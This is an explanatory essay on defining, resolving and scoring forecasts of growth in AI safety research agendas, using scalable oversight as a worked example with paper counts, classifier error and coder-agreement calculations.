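# Resolution criteria and scoring rules for forecasts of growth in AI safety research agendas

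## What a forecast of an agenda's growth contains

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers and funders divide it into agendas. An agenda is a line of research that shares a problem and an approach, even if its name changes. Work on debate (a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge), for example, continued under other names. *Appendices to the live agendas*, an offshoot of a survey of the field, lists debate in its "graveyard" of dead ideas, with the remark that it "is now called Critiques and ERO".

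There is no official list of AI safety research agendas. *A genealogy of AI safety* sorts the field into 17 directions, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series of surveys, has several dozen entries, many of them much narrower. Interpretability researchers, for example, look inside a trained model to work out how it represents concepts and arrives at its answers. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance by planning a cyberattack. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. All three agendas appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

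Forecasts of growth matter to anyone who must choose which agenda to commit years or money to. The Singapore statement's contributors hope to inform research funding, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists new researchers, policy people and funders among its intended readers. A doctoral student who picks a topic this winter will look for a job in it around 2030. An institute that hires a team takes a similar risk, with its employees' salaries at stake.

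Staff at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, attach predictions to the grants they recommend. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of them by March 2022, including a 60% chance that one grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months and two to three senior associates within six to nine months. Most such predictions concern a single grant, which is easier to follow up than a whole agenda. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) covers research topics rather than single grants. It provides a protocol for judging whether someone spotted a rising topic early and applies it to eight research funders.

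### What "will take off" leaves out

Suppose someone says, in December 2026, that scalable oversight will take off. It sounds like a forecast. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described how well-known pundits survive on sentences of this kind: they conjure up a vivid scenario and leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so that nobody can assess their accuracy. (Tetlock is a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments.)

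A forecast with a date can still be too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at which old predictions a reader could still mark right or wrong. A forecast from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone can check against the statistics. A forecast from 1964 gave a date range of 1972 to 1988 for "reliable weather forecasts", but no accuracy score at which a forecast becomes reliable.

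A forecast of an agenda's growth needs eight parts before anyone can resolve and score it: an agenda boundary, a measure, a starting value, a threshold, a date, a source, a judge and a probability. "Scalable oversight will take off" has none of these. It names an agenda but doesn't specify which work belongs to it.

The boundary determines which work counts. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* defines scalable oversight as ensuring alignment (roughly, that a system does what its makers intend) when it is impossible or impractical for people to evaluate the system's outputs directly. Its four example topics are debate; weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one; and iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, which use AI assistants to help people judge tasks too hard for them alone. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*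 has no entry called scalable oversight. It lists debate (6 outputs) and weak-to-strong generalization (4 outputs) under the heading "Make AI solve it", where three neighboring entries bring the total to 25. Two careful people using the same list can therefore start from 10 outputs or from 25. The remedy is a frozen definition, a description of what belongs to the agenda that the forecaster fixes at the outset and the judge applies unchanged at the end.

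A forecast also specifies a measure, the quantity that is supposed to rise. The usual choice is the number of papers, because papers are easy to count. Other measures are funding, use of the agenda's methods by AI companies, and headcount, which is best expressed in full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two half-time researchers count as one.

The starting value is the level of that measure on the day of the forecast. It can be hard to determine, for example when the measure is use by companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The starting value would then be zero, and a forecast that use will "double" would make no sense, because twice zero is zero. Yet the Singapore statement reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally,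 including for safety evaluations. These findings are probably compatible, since the first concerns specific protocols from the research literature and the second covers any AI system that checks another. But a forecaster who hasn't decided which of these to count can't tell whether the starting value is zero or already large.

The growth threshold is how much an agenda must increase to count as having grown. Without a number, "take off" might mean a rise of a fifth or a tenfold rise. Similarly, Muehlhauser's collection includes a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

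A forecast includes a date for checking the outcome. The form that Coefficient Giving's staff fill in specifies "ideally a date, not e.g. 'in one year'". The horizon is the time between making the forecast and that date. A forecast about papers also needs to state the period that the count covers, since 200 papers in 2028 and 200 papers between now and the end of 2028 are very different claims.

The source is where the judge will look up the number. Muehlhauser reports trouble with even a simple forecast, the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Sources for research agendas are newer than a census and more likely to disappear. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to consider what happens if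 a source stops publishing, and to name a substitute.

Someone then has to read the source and declare the result. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" covered, and the two sides ended up with an arbiter. Choosing the judge in advance is easier. It also guards against a bias that Prieto acknowledges at Coefficient Giving, where the person who scores a prediction is typically the person who wrote it and may interpret unclear cases generously without noticing.

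The last part is the probability. Muehlhauser points out that if half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the record looks very different if the forecaster gave them 50% than if they gave them 90%. The word "likely" is too vague, because readers take it to mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. Scoring also requires a number, since every scoring method compares the stated probability with what happened.

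Everything on the list except the probability belongs to the resolution criteria, the written rule for which observations settle the forecast and how. Metaculus recommends checking questions with the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to tell you definitively whether the event happened. "Scalable oversight will take off" fails because even a clairvoyant who had read every paper and every payroll of 2028 would have to ask what you meant.

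### The same agenda, growing and shrinking

Of the eight parts, people most often take the measure for granted, because papers, people and money usually rise together in a young field, though they don't have to. This table uses invented figures for scalable oversight under a single fixed boundary.

| Measure (invented figures) | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published in the year | 120 | 210 | +75% |
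| Researchers (FTE) | 80 | 80 | none |
| Funding in the year | $40 million | $30 million | −25% |

This scenario is plausible. Papers per researcher rise from 1.5 to about 2.6, which could happen if people write shorter papers or get more help from AI tools. Funding per researcher falls from $500,000 to $375,000, perhaps because computing gets cheaper or because some staff move from companies to universities.

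Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance that scalable oversight would "grow by at least half" by 2028, and that by then its paper count had grown that much, its headcount had not, and its funding had fallen. No further fact about 2028 can settle which measure the forecaster meant, so the forecast was never true or false. The forecaster will still feel it came true, because at least one measure supports it.

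A forecast measured in papers must also specify whether it means their number or their share of the field. In the invented example, if all safety papers rose from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, scalable oversight would fall from 12% of the field to 10.5% even though its output rose by 90 papers a year. Interpretability has followed a similar pattern. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The number of such papers still rose, because the field grew by far more than the roughly 72% needed to keep it steady. A forecast made in 2020 that interpretability would decline would therefore have been correct for its share of papers but not for their number.

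### Where the probability comes from

Once the measure is chosen, the sensible starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is the share of comparable agendas or topics that passed the same threshold over the same horizon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 12 of 60 comparable agendas doubled their yearly paper count within two years, a base rate of 20%. A forecaster who gives scalable oversight a 60% chance of doubling is claiming to know something that sets it apart from those agendas, and should be able to say what it is.

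Readers also need the base rate to judge how impressive a correct forecast is. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster can make many correct forecasts by making only easy ones, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. If nine out of ten agendas pass a growth threshold, a forecaster who predicts that every agenda will pass it will be right nine times out of ten without helping a funder choose between them.

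A forecast might distinguish one agenda from the others by an indicator, something measurable at the forecast date that people think precedes growth. A sudden influx of first-time authors and a new grant program are both plausible indicators. A backtest can show whether an indicator deserves any weight by trying the method on past dates, using only what was known then. For example, a forecaster could go back to the end of 2022, pick the agendas with the most first-time authors, and check whether they had grown more than the rest by the end of 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) does this kind of work for AI research as a whole. It defines an early-warning signature for topics about to expand, tests it on data that weren't used to construct it, and then derives a forecast for 2026 to 2028.

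### Growth is not merit

A forecast of growth can have all eight parts, rest on a good base rate and turn out correct without showing whether the agenda was worth growing. A rise in papers, people or money doesn't establish that the work is good, that the problem is important, or that the agenda has made AI systems safer. An agenda can grow because its papers are easy to write and get into conferences. It can also shrink because it solved its problem, or because its methods became routine engineering that nobody publishes.

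An agenda's growth or decline doesn't show how valuable it is. The Singapore statement lists scalable oversight among the field's research priorities, but warns in the same section that its techniques "are not uniquely useful for safety" and may even add to the risk if developers use them to push capabilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor. On that view, growth in the agenda could be bad for safety. The statement also says that the unique practical value of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, is unclear. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group in *Whose Safety?*, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but that doesn't show whether its questions about the nature of goal-directed systems need answers.

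Gil calls a question "misaligned" when it fails to cover what the person asking it cares about, even if the question is clear. Gil accepts a proxy that carries a lot of information about the real concern, as credible press reports do about who won an election. The number of scalable oversight papers that appear in 2028 is a much weaker proxy for a funder who wants to know where a million dollars would do most for safety.

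That funder needs a second forecast, with its own measure of merit. Merit is harder to measure than the number of papers, but it can be done. One prediction that Prieto reproduces gives a 75% chance that an expert whom the staff trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. One person's opinion is a narrow basis for a large decision, but it is about the quality of the work, and the grantee could earn a good opinion without hiring anyone.

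## Deciding which work belongs to an agenda

A forecaster can define an agenda's boundary with a keyword query, a written codebook, a citation cluster, a list of authors or organizations, or an expert panel. Each method misclassifies some papers, and the errors that matter most to a growth forecast are those that change over time. A method that misses a tenth of an agenda's papers every year still gives the right growth rate, but if it misses a tenth in 2026 and a third in 2028, a growing agenda can appear to shrink.

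### Five ways to draw the boundary

A keyword query counts every paper whose title or abstract contains certain words. Anyone can repeat it in minutes, but it picks up papers that use the same words for something else. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* searched for "alignment" and had to filter out papers on sequence indexing. It also notes that some academics prefer "steerability", so a search for "alignment" alone misses their work. Queries also become less accurate when a term spreads beyond safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 RLHF papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The count rose because RLHF "stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice". A forecaster who predicted in 2021 that RLHF would grow as a safety agenda would have been scored as correct,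 even though the 71-fold increase came largely from ordinary engineering.

A codebook is a written definition with rules for hard cases, which people or a language model apply to one paper at a time. Coders can distinguish value alignment from image alignment because they read the word in context. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers in two stages. A lenient screen kept anything that might concern safety or ethics, and a stricter reading then dropped papers in which that concern was secondary. The stricter reading kept 2,182 of 3,172 safety candidates. The screen's known mistakes include papers on the security of narrow models, and the method misses any safety content that appears only in the body of a paper.

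A codebook's wording stays fixed while the field changes. *Whose Safety?* classifies research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) as safety if the model is a language model, but as reliability if it is a narrow vision model. When researchers switch from vision to language models, the safety count rises even if they keep doing the same kind of work. A language model used as the coder can also change, because companies update and withdraw their models. A forecaster can limit that risk by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

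A citation cluster is a group of papers that an algorithm puts together because they cite each other unusually often. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the research center CSET, maintains nearly 92,000 of them. According to its *Documentation*, ETO links articles that cite each other or have similar titles and abstracts, then searches for the grouping with the densest links inside each group. Because the algorithm involves chance, ETO runs it five times and discards citation links whose two articles land in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. It also dissolves clusters of fewer than 50 articles and moves their articles to the nearest larger cluster.

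Clusters do not depend on agreed vocabulary, which helps when one agenda has several names. But some clusters have no clear theme, and a small agenda can be grouped with a larger, related one. ETO forms clusters using only articles more than 1,000 days old and last did so in the summer of 2025, so nothing published after about autumn 2022 affected the cluster boundaries. ETO adds newer articles to the cluster they cite most and may move them later. If an agenda started in 2024, its papers would therefore be counted as growth in some older agenda.

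Selecting papers by a list of authors or organizations includes their work on other topics and misses relevant work by everyone else. Even one company's output can be hard to capture. A reader of IAPS's *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* complained that it missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. Lists also become less complete as newcomers enter the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which tracks papers at three machine-learning conferences, checked safety papers for a link to a known safety organization or funder. It found one for 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. A count of only the linked papers would have risen 30-fold, while the total number of safety papers rose more than 100-fold.

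Experts can recognize an agenda that has no standard name or citation pattern yet, but their judgment is hard to repeat and depends on how long they look. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is based on about two hours of work per entry. Its compilers then asked 10 friends to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. It warns that the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance. Some errors still got through. A reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that three outputs under one entry had titles that didn't exist, apparently invented by a language model, although the links led to real work.

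An expert list is especially unreliable as a measure of growth. The yearly review went from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, and its compilers wrote, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have grown to only about 360.

For a forecast about papers, the codebook is the best of the five methods because a judge can reapply it to both the starting year and the final year. The other methods can still supply candidate papers to check against the codebook, and experts can settle the cases it leaves unclear.

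### How far the definition moves the total

ETO uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety research, covering work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with "minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition includes robustness, explainability, undesired bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems, but usually leaves out privacy-preserving machine learning, purely theoretical ethics and research agendas. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses this definition and counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The three-conference tracker, which uses a narrow definition centered on highly capable systems and misalignment, has 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026.

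ETO's total is 19 times the tracker's, but the two differ in years, corpus and definition. The tracker has 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, so over roughly the same years the gap is more than 200-fold. Different definitions can't explain all of that gap, because the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers of any kind in those five years, about half of ETO's total.

Isolating the effect of definition requires applying two definitions to the same papers. *Whose Safety?* compares its own narrow labels with those of Roytburg and Miller (2025), whose *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a broad definition that includes robustness and uncertainty. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety, only 27.3%, or about 514, met the narrow definition. Most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning. The narrow definition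 also added about 164 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics or explainability. The total for the same corpus therefore fell from 1,882 to about 678, nearly a factor of three.

ETO's definition may differ from the narrow one by more than that, since it also includes bias. Even so, most of the 200-fold gap probably comes from the corpus, because ETO ran its classifier on every English-language AI article in a collection of more than 287 million scholarly works.

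The choice of corpus also affects some agendas far more than others. Control researchers design safety measures meant to hold even if an AI system tries to subvert them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 outputs on control from a single year, many of them presumably preprints and blog posts. *Whose Safety?* includes only 2 papers on control from six years of ten conferences, compared with 113 on scalable oversight. A conference count is therefore a reasonable starting value for scalable oversight but close to useless for control.

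A broad definition can also make a field appear to grow when it hasn't. ETO had staff label articles by hand, wrote simple rules to predict those labels, and kept the rules that were right for at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It then used the rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the result. Most of the rules looked for keywords, but ETO also used other clues, such as publication year. If the classifier learned that recent articles are more likely to concern safety, it will label more articles from recent years as safety research even when the work is no different.

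Even a fixed definition doesn't guarantee a stable series. ETO reported that 30% of its 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, had American authors. A newer ETO release, *AI safety*, gives an American total of 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. It puts the American share at 21%, which implies a worldwide total of about 56,000. Moving the window forward by a year should have raised the American total, because the same release shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Something in the corpus, the classifier or the records of authors' affiliations must have changed between releases. A forecaster who took the starting value from one release and the final value from the other would be measuring that change as well as growth in research.

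### Testing whether two coders agree

Before relying on a codebook, a forecaster should have two coders apply it separately to the same papers. Suppose they read 100 papers. They include the same 30 and exclude the same 55, so they agree on 85%. Of the other 15, one coder includes 8 and the other includes the remaining 7.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The coders include 38 and 37 papers. If they had picked papers at random at those rates, they would both include 0.38 × 0.37 = 14.1% of them and both exclude 0.62 × 0.63 = 39.1%, so they would agree on 53.1% without any shared understanding of the rules. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

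κ = (0.85 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.68

Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the usual scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the coding is. In *Whose Safety?*, a second language model agreed with the main one 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Most papers passed that test, so two careless coders who nearly always answered yes would also have agreed often. Kappa can be too harsh when one answer dominates, so the study also reports Gwet's AC1, which is more stable in such cases and was 0.79.

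Lopsided cases are normal for a single agenda, because almost every paper falls outside it. Suppose two coders read 1,000 papers. Both include the same 10, and each includes 5 that the other leaves out. They agree on 99% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.66, but disagree on 10 of the 20 that at least one of them included. Each coder reports a total of 15, so comparing totals would not reveal the disagreement.

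When coders disagree, a person can settle the case and clarify the rule. In *Whose Safety?*, one author judged all 131 disagreements between the two models and sided with the main model in 96. On the first screen, however, the second model was right in 18 of 30 disagreements, and all 18 were papers that the main model had wrongly kept. Reviewing only disagreements can't catch papers that both models got wrong in the same way, so a forecaster should also spot-check some papers on which the coders agree.

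### How classifier errors shrink measured growth

A classifier can be accurate by ordinary standards and still badly misestimate an agenda's growth. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the papers that belong to the agenda (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99% of those that don't (its specificity). If the agenda's true share of the field doubles from 1% to 2%, the share measured by the classifier rises only from about 1.9% to 2.8%, an increase of about 47%.

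| Per 10,000 papers (invented figures) | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that belong to the agenda | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, found by the classifier | 90 | 180 |
| Other papers wrongly included | 99 | 98 |
| Measured total | 189 | 278 |

The measured share rises from 1.89% to 2.78%, a factor of about 1.5. A forecast that the agenda's share would double has come true, but a judge who relies on the classifier will mark it wrong. The true share would have to reach about 3.1% before the measured share doubled.

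The false positives make the percentage increase look smaller, because their number barely changes between the two years and they add about a hundred papers to both totals. The missed papers don't affect the percentage, because the classifier misses the same proportion each year.

If the error rates are known, subtracting 0.01 from the measured share and dividing by 0.89 gives the true share. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. If the classifier wrongly included 1.5% of outside papers and the correction assumed 1%, a true first-year share of 1% would be estimated at about 1.6%. Estimating an error rate that small precisely takes thousands of hand-labeled papers.

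An easier method is to have people read every paper the classifier includes, in this example 189 for the first year and 278 for the later one. Removing the false positives leaves 90 and 180, so the measured count doubles, as it should. This is the reason to use a lenient screen followed by a strict reading. The method works as long as the screen's sensitivity is the same in both years, which a judge can check by also reading a sample of rejected papers from each year.

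### Published lists of agendas

A forecast that scalable oversight will outgrow other agendas needs a candidate population, meaning the full list of agendas being compared. This list should already exist when the forecast is made, because someone who compiles it later is likely to leave out agendas that faded.

The yearly Shallow review has the most detailed list of agendas. Its latest edition, from 2025, covers work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025 and has about 70 agendas. The compilers group work by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They tried automated clustering, but it "wasn't very good". The same paper can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries counts some work more than once. Entries range from 2 outputs to 57.

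The compilers call the taxonomy "specific to this year", as its changing treatment of scalable oversight shows. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, said in 2023 that the big labs "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight". In the 2025 edition no agenda has that heading, although the entries for Google DeepMind and Anthropic still refer readers to it. That edition has entries under "Make AI solve it" and 12 outputs under a separate heading for black-box methods, including a debate paper with "A New Scalable Oversight Protocol" in its title.

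Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, used an algorithm to find five clusters in a collection of alignment research, which *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) restates with examples. One cluster, "tool alignment", includes scalable oversight, interpretability and the alignment of large language models. The clusters were a useful map of the field in 2022, but a forecaster can't use them to ask whether scalable oversight will outgrow interpretability, because both are in the same cluster.

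| List | Entries | Basis of the division | Place of scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | About 70, overlapping | Methods, aims and communities | Spread over several entries |
| *Whose Safety?* | 19, in seven groups | Published research agendas | Own entry, 113 papers |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 17 | Subject of each paper | Own entry, 164 papers |
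| *Researching Alignment Research* | 5 | Automated clustering | Inside "tool alignment" |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | A few broad areas with subsections | Stages such as assessing risk and building systems | Among the field's priorities |

For the forecast about scalable oversight, the 17 conference categories are the most practical. Each paper belongs to exactly one of them, and the prompts and data are public. Five have fewer than ten papers in eight years, too few for a meaningful growth rate, which leaves a small population of 12. The Shallow review has several times as many agendas, but someone would first have to define each one and recount the papers.

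### A frozen definition of scalable oversight

Existing definitions of scalable oversight agree on the core and differ at the edges. The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, describes it as assessing AI performance on tasks where "expertise, cost, or time" limits human evaluation. Taken literally, the word "cost" would admit every paper in which one model grades another to save on wages, and the count could then swell the way the RLHF count did. The *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* has a similar problem, because it includes cases where direct evaluation is merely impractical. A forecaster could fix the following text in December 2026:

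A paper belongs to scalable oversight if its title and abstract show that a main aim is to develop, test or analyze a way to judge or train an AI system on tasks whose results its supervisors cannot reliably check alone with the time and expertise they have. The supervisors may be people or AI systems weaker than the one they supervise. Experiments on easier tasks count if the paper presents them as a step toward such supervision. Debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling, weak-to-strong generalization and AI-written critiques count under any name if they meet this test. The agenda excludes automated grading that only saves money, methods that work mainly by reading a model's internal activations, and protocols meant mainly to stop a model from sabotaging its supervisors. If the abstract leaves the matter unclear, the paper does not count.

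The main-aim requirement excludes papers that mention oversight only in a closing sentence. The exclusion of sabotage follows UK AISI, which treats control as a separate area. The rule for unclear abstracts comes from ETO. The words "under any name" cover work that researchers relabel after the forecast date.

A 2024 OpenAI paper on prover-verifier games is a borderline case. In these games, a strong model learns to write solutions that a smaller model can check. IAPS filed the paper under "enhancing human feedback", and a reader objected to an automated label that put it under mechanistic interpretability. The test problems were grade-school mathematics, which people can check themselves, but the paper still counts because it presents the method as a possible help in aligning superhuman models.

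*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* does not count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* files it under post-training methods. The paper improves an automated checker of mathematical reasoning by estimating how uncertain the checker is about each step. It mainly aims to make the verification of mathematics more reliable, and it does not claim that people are unable to check the answers. A lenient coder might still include it because such a checker stands in for human judgment.

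## Measuring growth in papers

Once the definition of scalable oversight is fixed, a judge can count the papers on it in 2026 and again in 2028. The growth rate still depends on which sources the judge searches and on how much the surrounding research fields grew between those years.

### The conference tracker

The most useful public record is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers the three major machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 and labeled each one as AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned every safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. The prompts, the data and the model's reasoning for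 each safety paper are public, so anyone can check a label that looks wrong.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

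The last row covers only part of the year. The tracker doesn't yet include papers from NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, which is scheduled for December 6 to 13 (NeurIPS, 2026). Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, put its main track at 7,896 papers, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR.

The missing NeurIPS papers make a large difference to any starting count taken from the table today. Without them, safety papers appear to have risen by 34% from 2025 to 2026. The compilers found that the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers. If the NeurIPS share is also 8.3%, it will add about 660 papers and bring the 2026 total to roughly 1,660, more than double the 2025 count. Scalable oversight has averaged 7% of safety papers, which would be about 70 papers without NeurIPS and 117 with it. A forecaster who started from 70 and compared it with a complete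 2028 would record growth of two-thirds even if the full-year count had stayed the same. The safety share is much less sensitive to the missing conference, because both the safety papers and the total leave it out.

Over all eight years, the subdomains divide as follows.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
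| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The five largest subdomains account for 81% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This seems to conflict with *Whose Safety?*, which reports that interpretability and related work made up more than half of safety papers in 2020 and that their share has declined since. The two sources probably differ because *Whose Safety?* classifies the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability, which excludes much of what the tracker counts as early safety research. A 2020 forecast about interpretability's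 share of safety papers could therefore resolve differently depending on which source is used.

The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its compilers call a large part of safety work. They suggest reading it as a record of how safety enters mainstream AI research. They say the border between safety and neighboring classes, such as truthfulness, is fuzzy. The tracker does not score papers' relevance to catastrophic risk, because language models judged it poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it.

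### Three meanings of growth

A count of an agenda's papers is the product of three quantities:

agenda papers = all AI papers × safety's share of AI papers × the agenda's share of safety papers

An agenda's growth factor is the product of three others: growth in total papers at the conferences, in safety's share of those papers, and in the agenda's share of safety papers. From 2022 to 2025, total papers at the three conferences grew 2.45-fold and safety's share rose 6.3-fold, so the number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744. An agenda whose share of safety papers stayed constant also grew 15.5-fold. Someone who predicted in 2022 that such an agenda would grow at least tenfold was right, but the same prediction would have been right for nearly any agenda on the list.

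The next table works this through for scalable oversight. The totals are the tracker's, but the yearly counts for the agenda are invented.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 4,998 | 12,249 | 2.5 |
| Safety papers | 48 | 744 | 15.5 |
| Scalable oversight papers (invented) | 4 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Its share of all accepted papers | 0.08% | 0.41% | 5.1 |
| Its share of safety papers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 0.8 |

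On these figures, scalable oversight grew 12.5-fold in number of papers and fivefold as a share of all AI papers, but shrank by a fifth as a share of safety papers. Each measure suits a different reader. The raw count matters to someone who has to read the papers, review them or fill a workshop program with them. The share of all AI papers shows whether machine-learning researchers in general are turning to the agenda, which a doctoral student hoping for a job outside the safety organizations would want to know. A funder choosing between agendas with a fixed safety budget needs the share of safety papers.

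In the example, one borderline paper in 2022 can reverse the result. If the true count that year was three papers instead of four, the agenda's share of safety papers was 6.3%, and it rose by 2025 instead of falling. The example's numbers are invented, but any agenda with about 7% of the 48 safety papers in 2022 would have only three or four. By 2025, 7% is about 52 papers, and one more or less changes the count by 2%. Forecasts that start from 2025 or later are therefore much less sensitive to how a single paper is classified than tests of old forecasts that start from 2022.

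### Where to look for papers

Conference papers are the easiest to count because each conference publishes a fixed list. Preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, appear sooner and include work that no conference accepted. Most are on arXiv, a server that covers physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields.

Searching for safety papers can itself create apparent growth. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used the AI model Claude to keep the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. The database now has close to 4,000. Its compiler says it leans toward the subjects of the starting list and is missing papers, "especially from 2020 and 2021". Missing more early papers than late ones makes every agenda appear to have grown faster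 than it did. After one reader noticed gaps in the interpretability work, the compiler found that the database had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal that published well-known interpretability articles until 2021.

Forum posts are even harder to count. Much safety research first appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and some of it never appears anywhere else. The same compiler's first search found only a couple of posts, and there was no obvious systematic way to find the rest. Posts are also not a consistent unit, since a series of six may contain as much research as one paper, or less. A count of posts therefore needs a rule about length or content, and someone has to apply that rule to thousands of posts.

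For some agendas, though, a count that excludes preprints and posts misses nearly all the work. Control barely appears in *Whose Safety?* and has only 9 papers in the tracker over eight years. The Shallow review's web page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 17 papers on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a supervisor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, while the tracker's whole monitoring category has 53 papers over eight years. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, account for 5 conference papers, and AI welfare accounts for 2. If AI welfare had four papers in 2028, the conference count would show a very large percentage increase, which would indicate almost nothing about how many people work on it. Forecasts about these agendas need a count that includes preprints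 and posts, or a measure other than papers.

A count that combines sources has to exclude duplicates, because the same work may appear as a forum post in March, a preprint in May, a workshop paper in July and a conference paper in December. If researchers in one agenda start publishing each piece of work in more of these places, a count that includes duplicates will rise even if they do no more research.

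### Dates, versions and mixed topics

The year a paper is assigned to can depend on whether the count uses preprints or conference papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set its 2027 deadline at November 2, 2026 and will meet in June 2027. Authors had to submit each paper to arXiv before the deadline, so a preprint count will generally put these papers in 2026, while a conference count will put the accepted ones in 2027. Either count is acceptable, but using one for a forecast's starting value and the other for its final value shifts some papers by a year, which is a large error in a field that more than doubles in a year.

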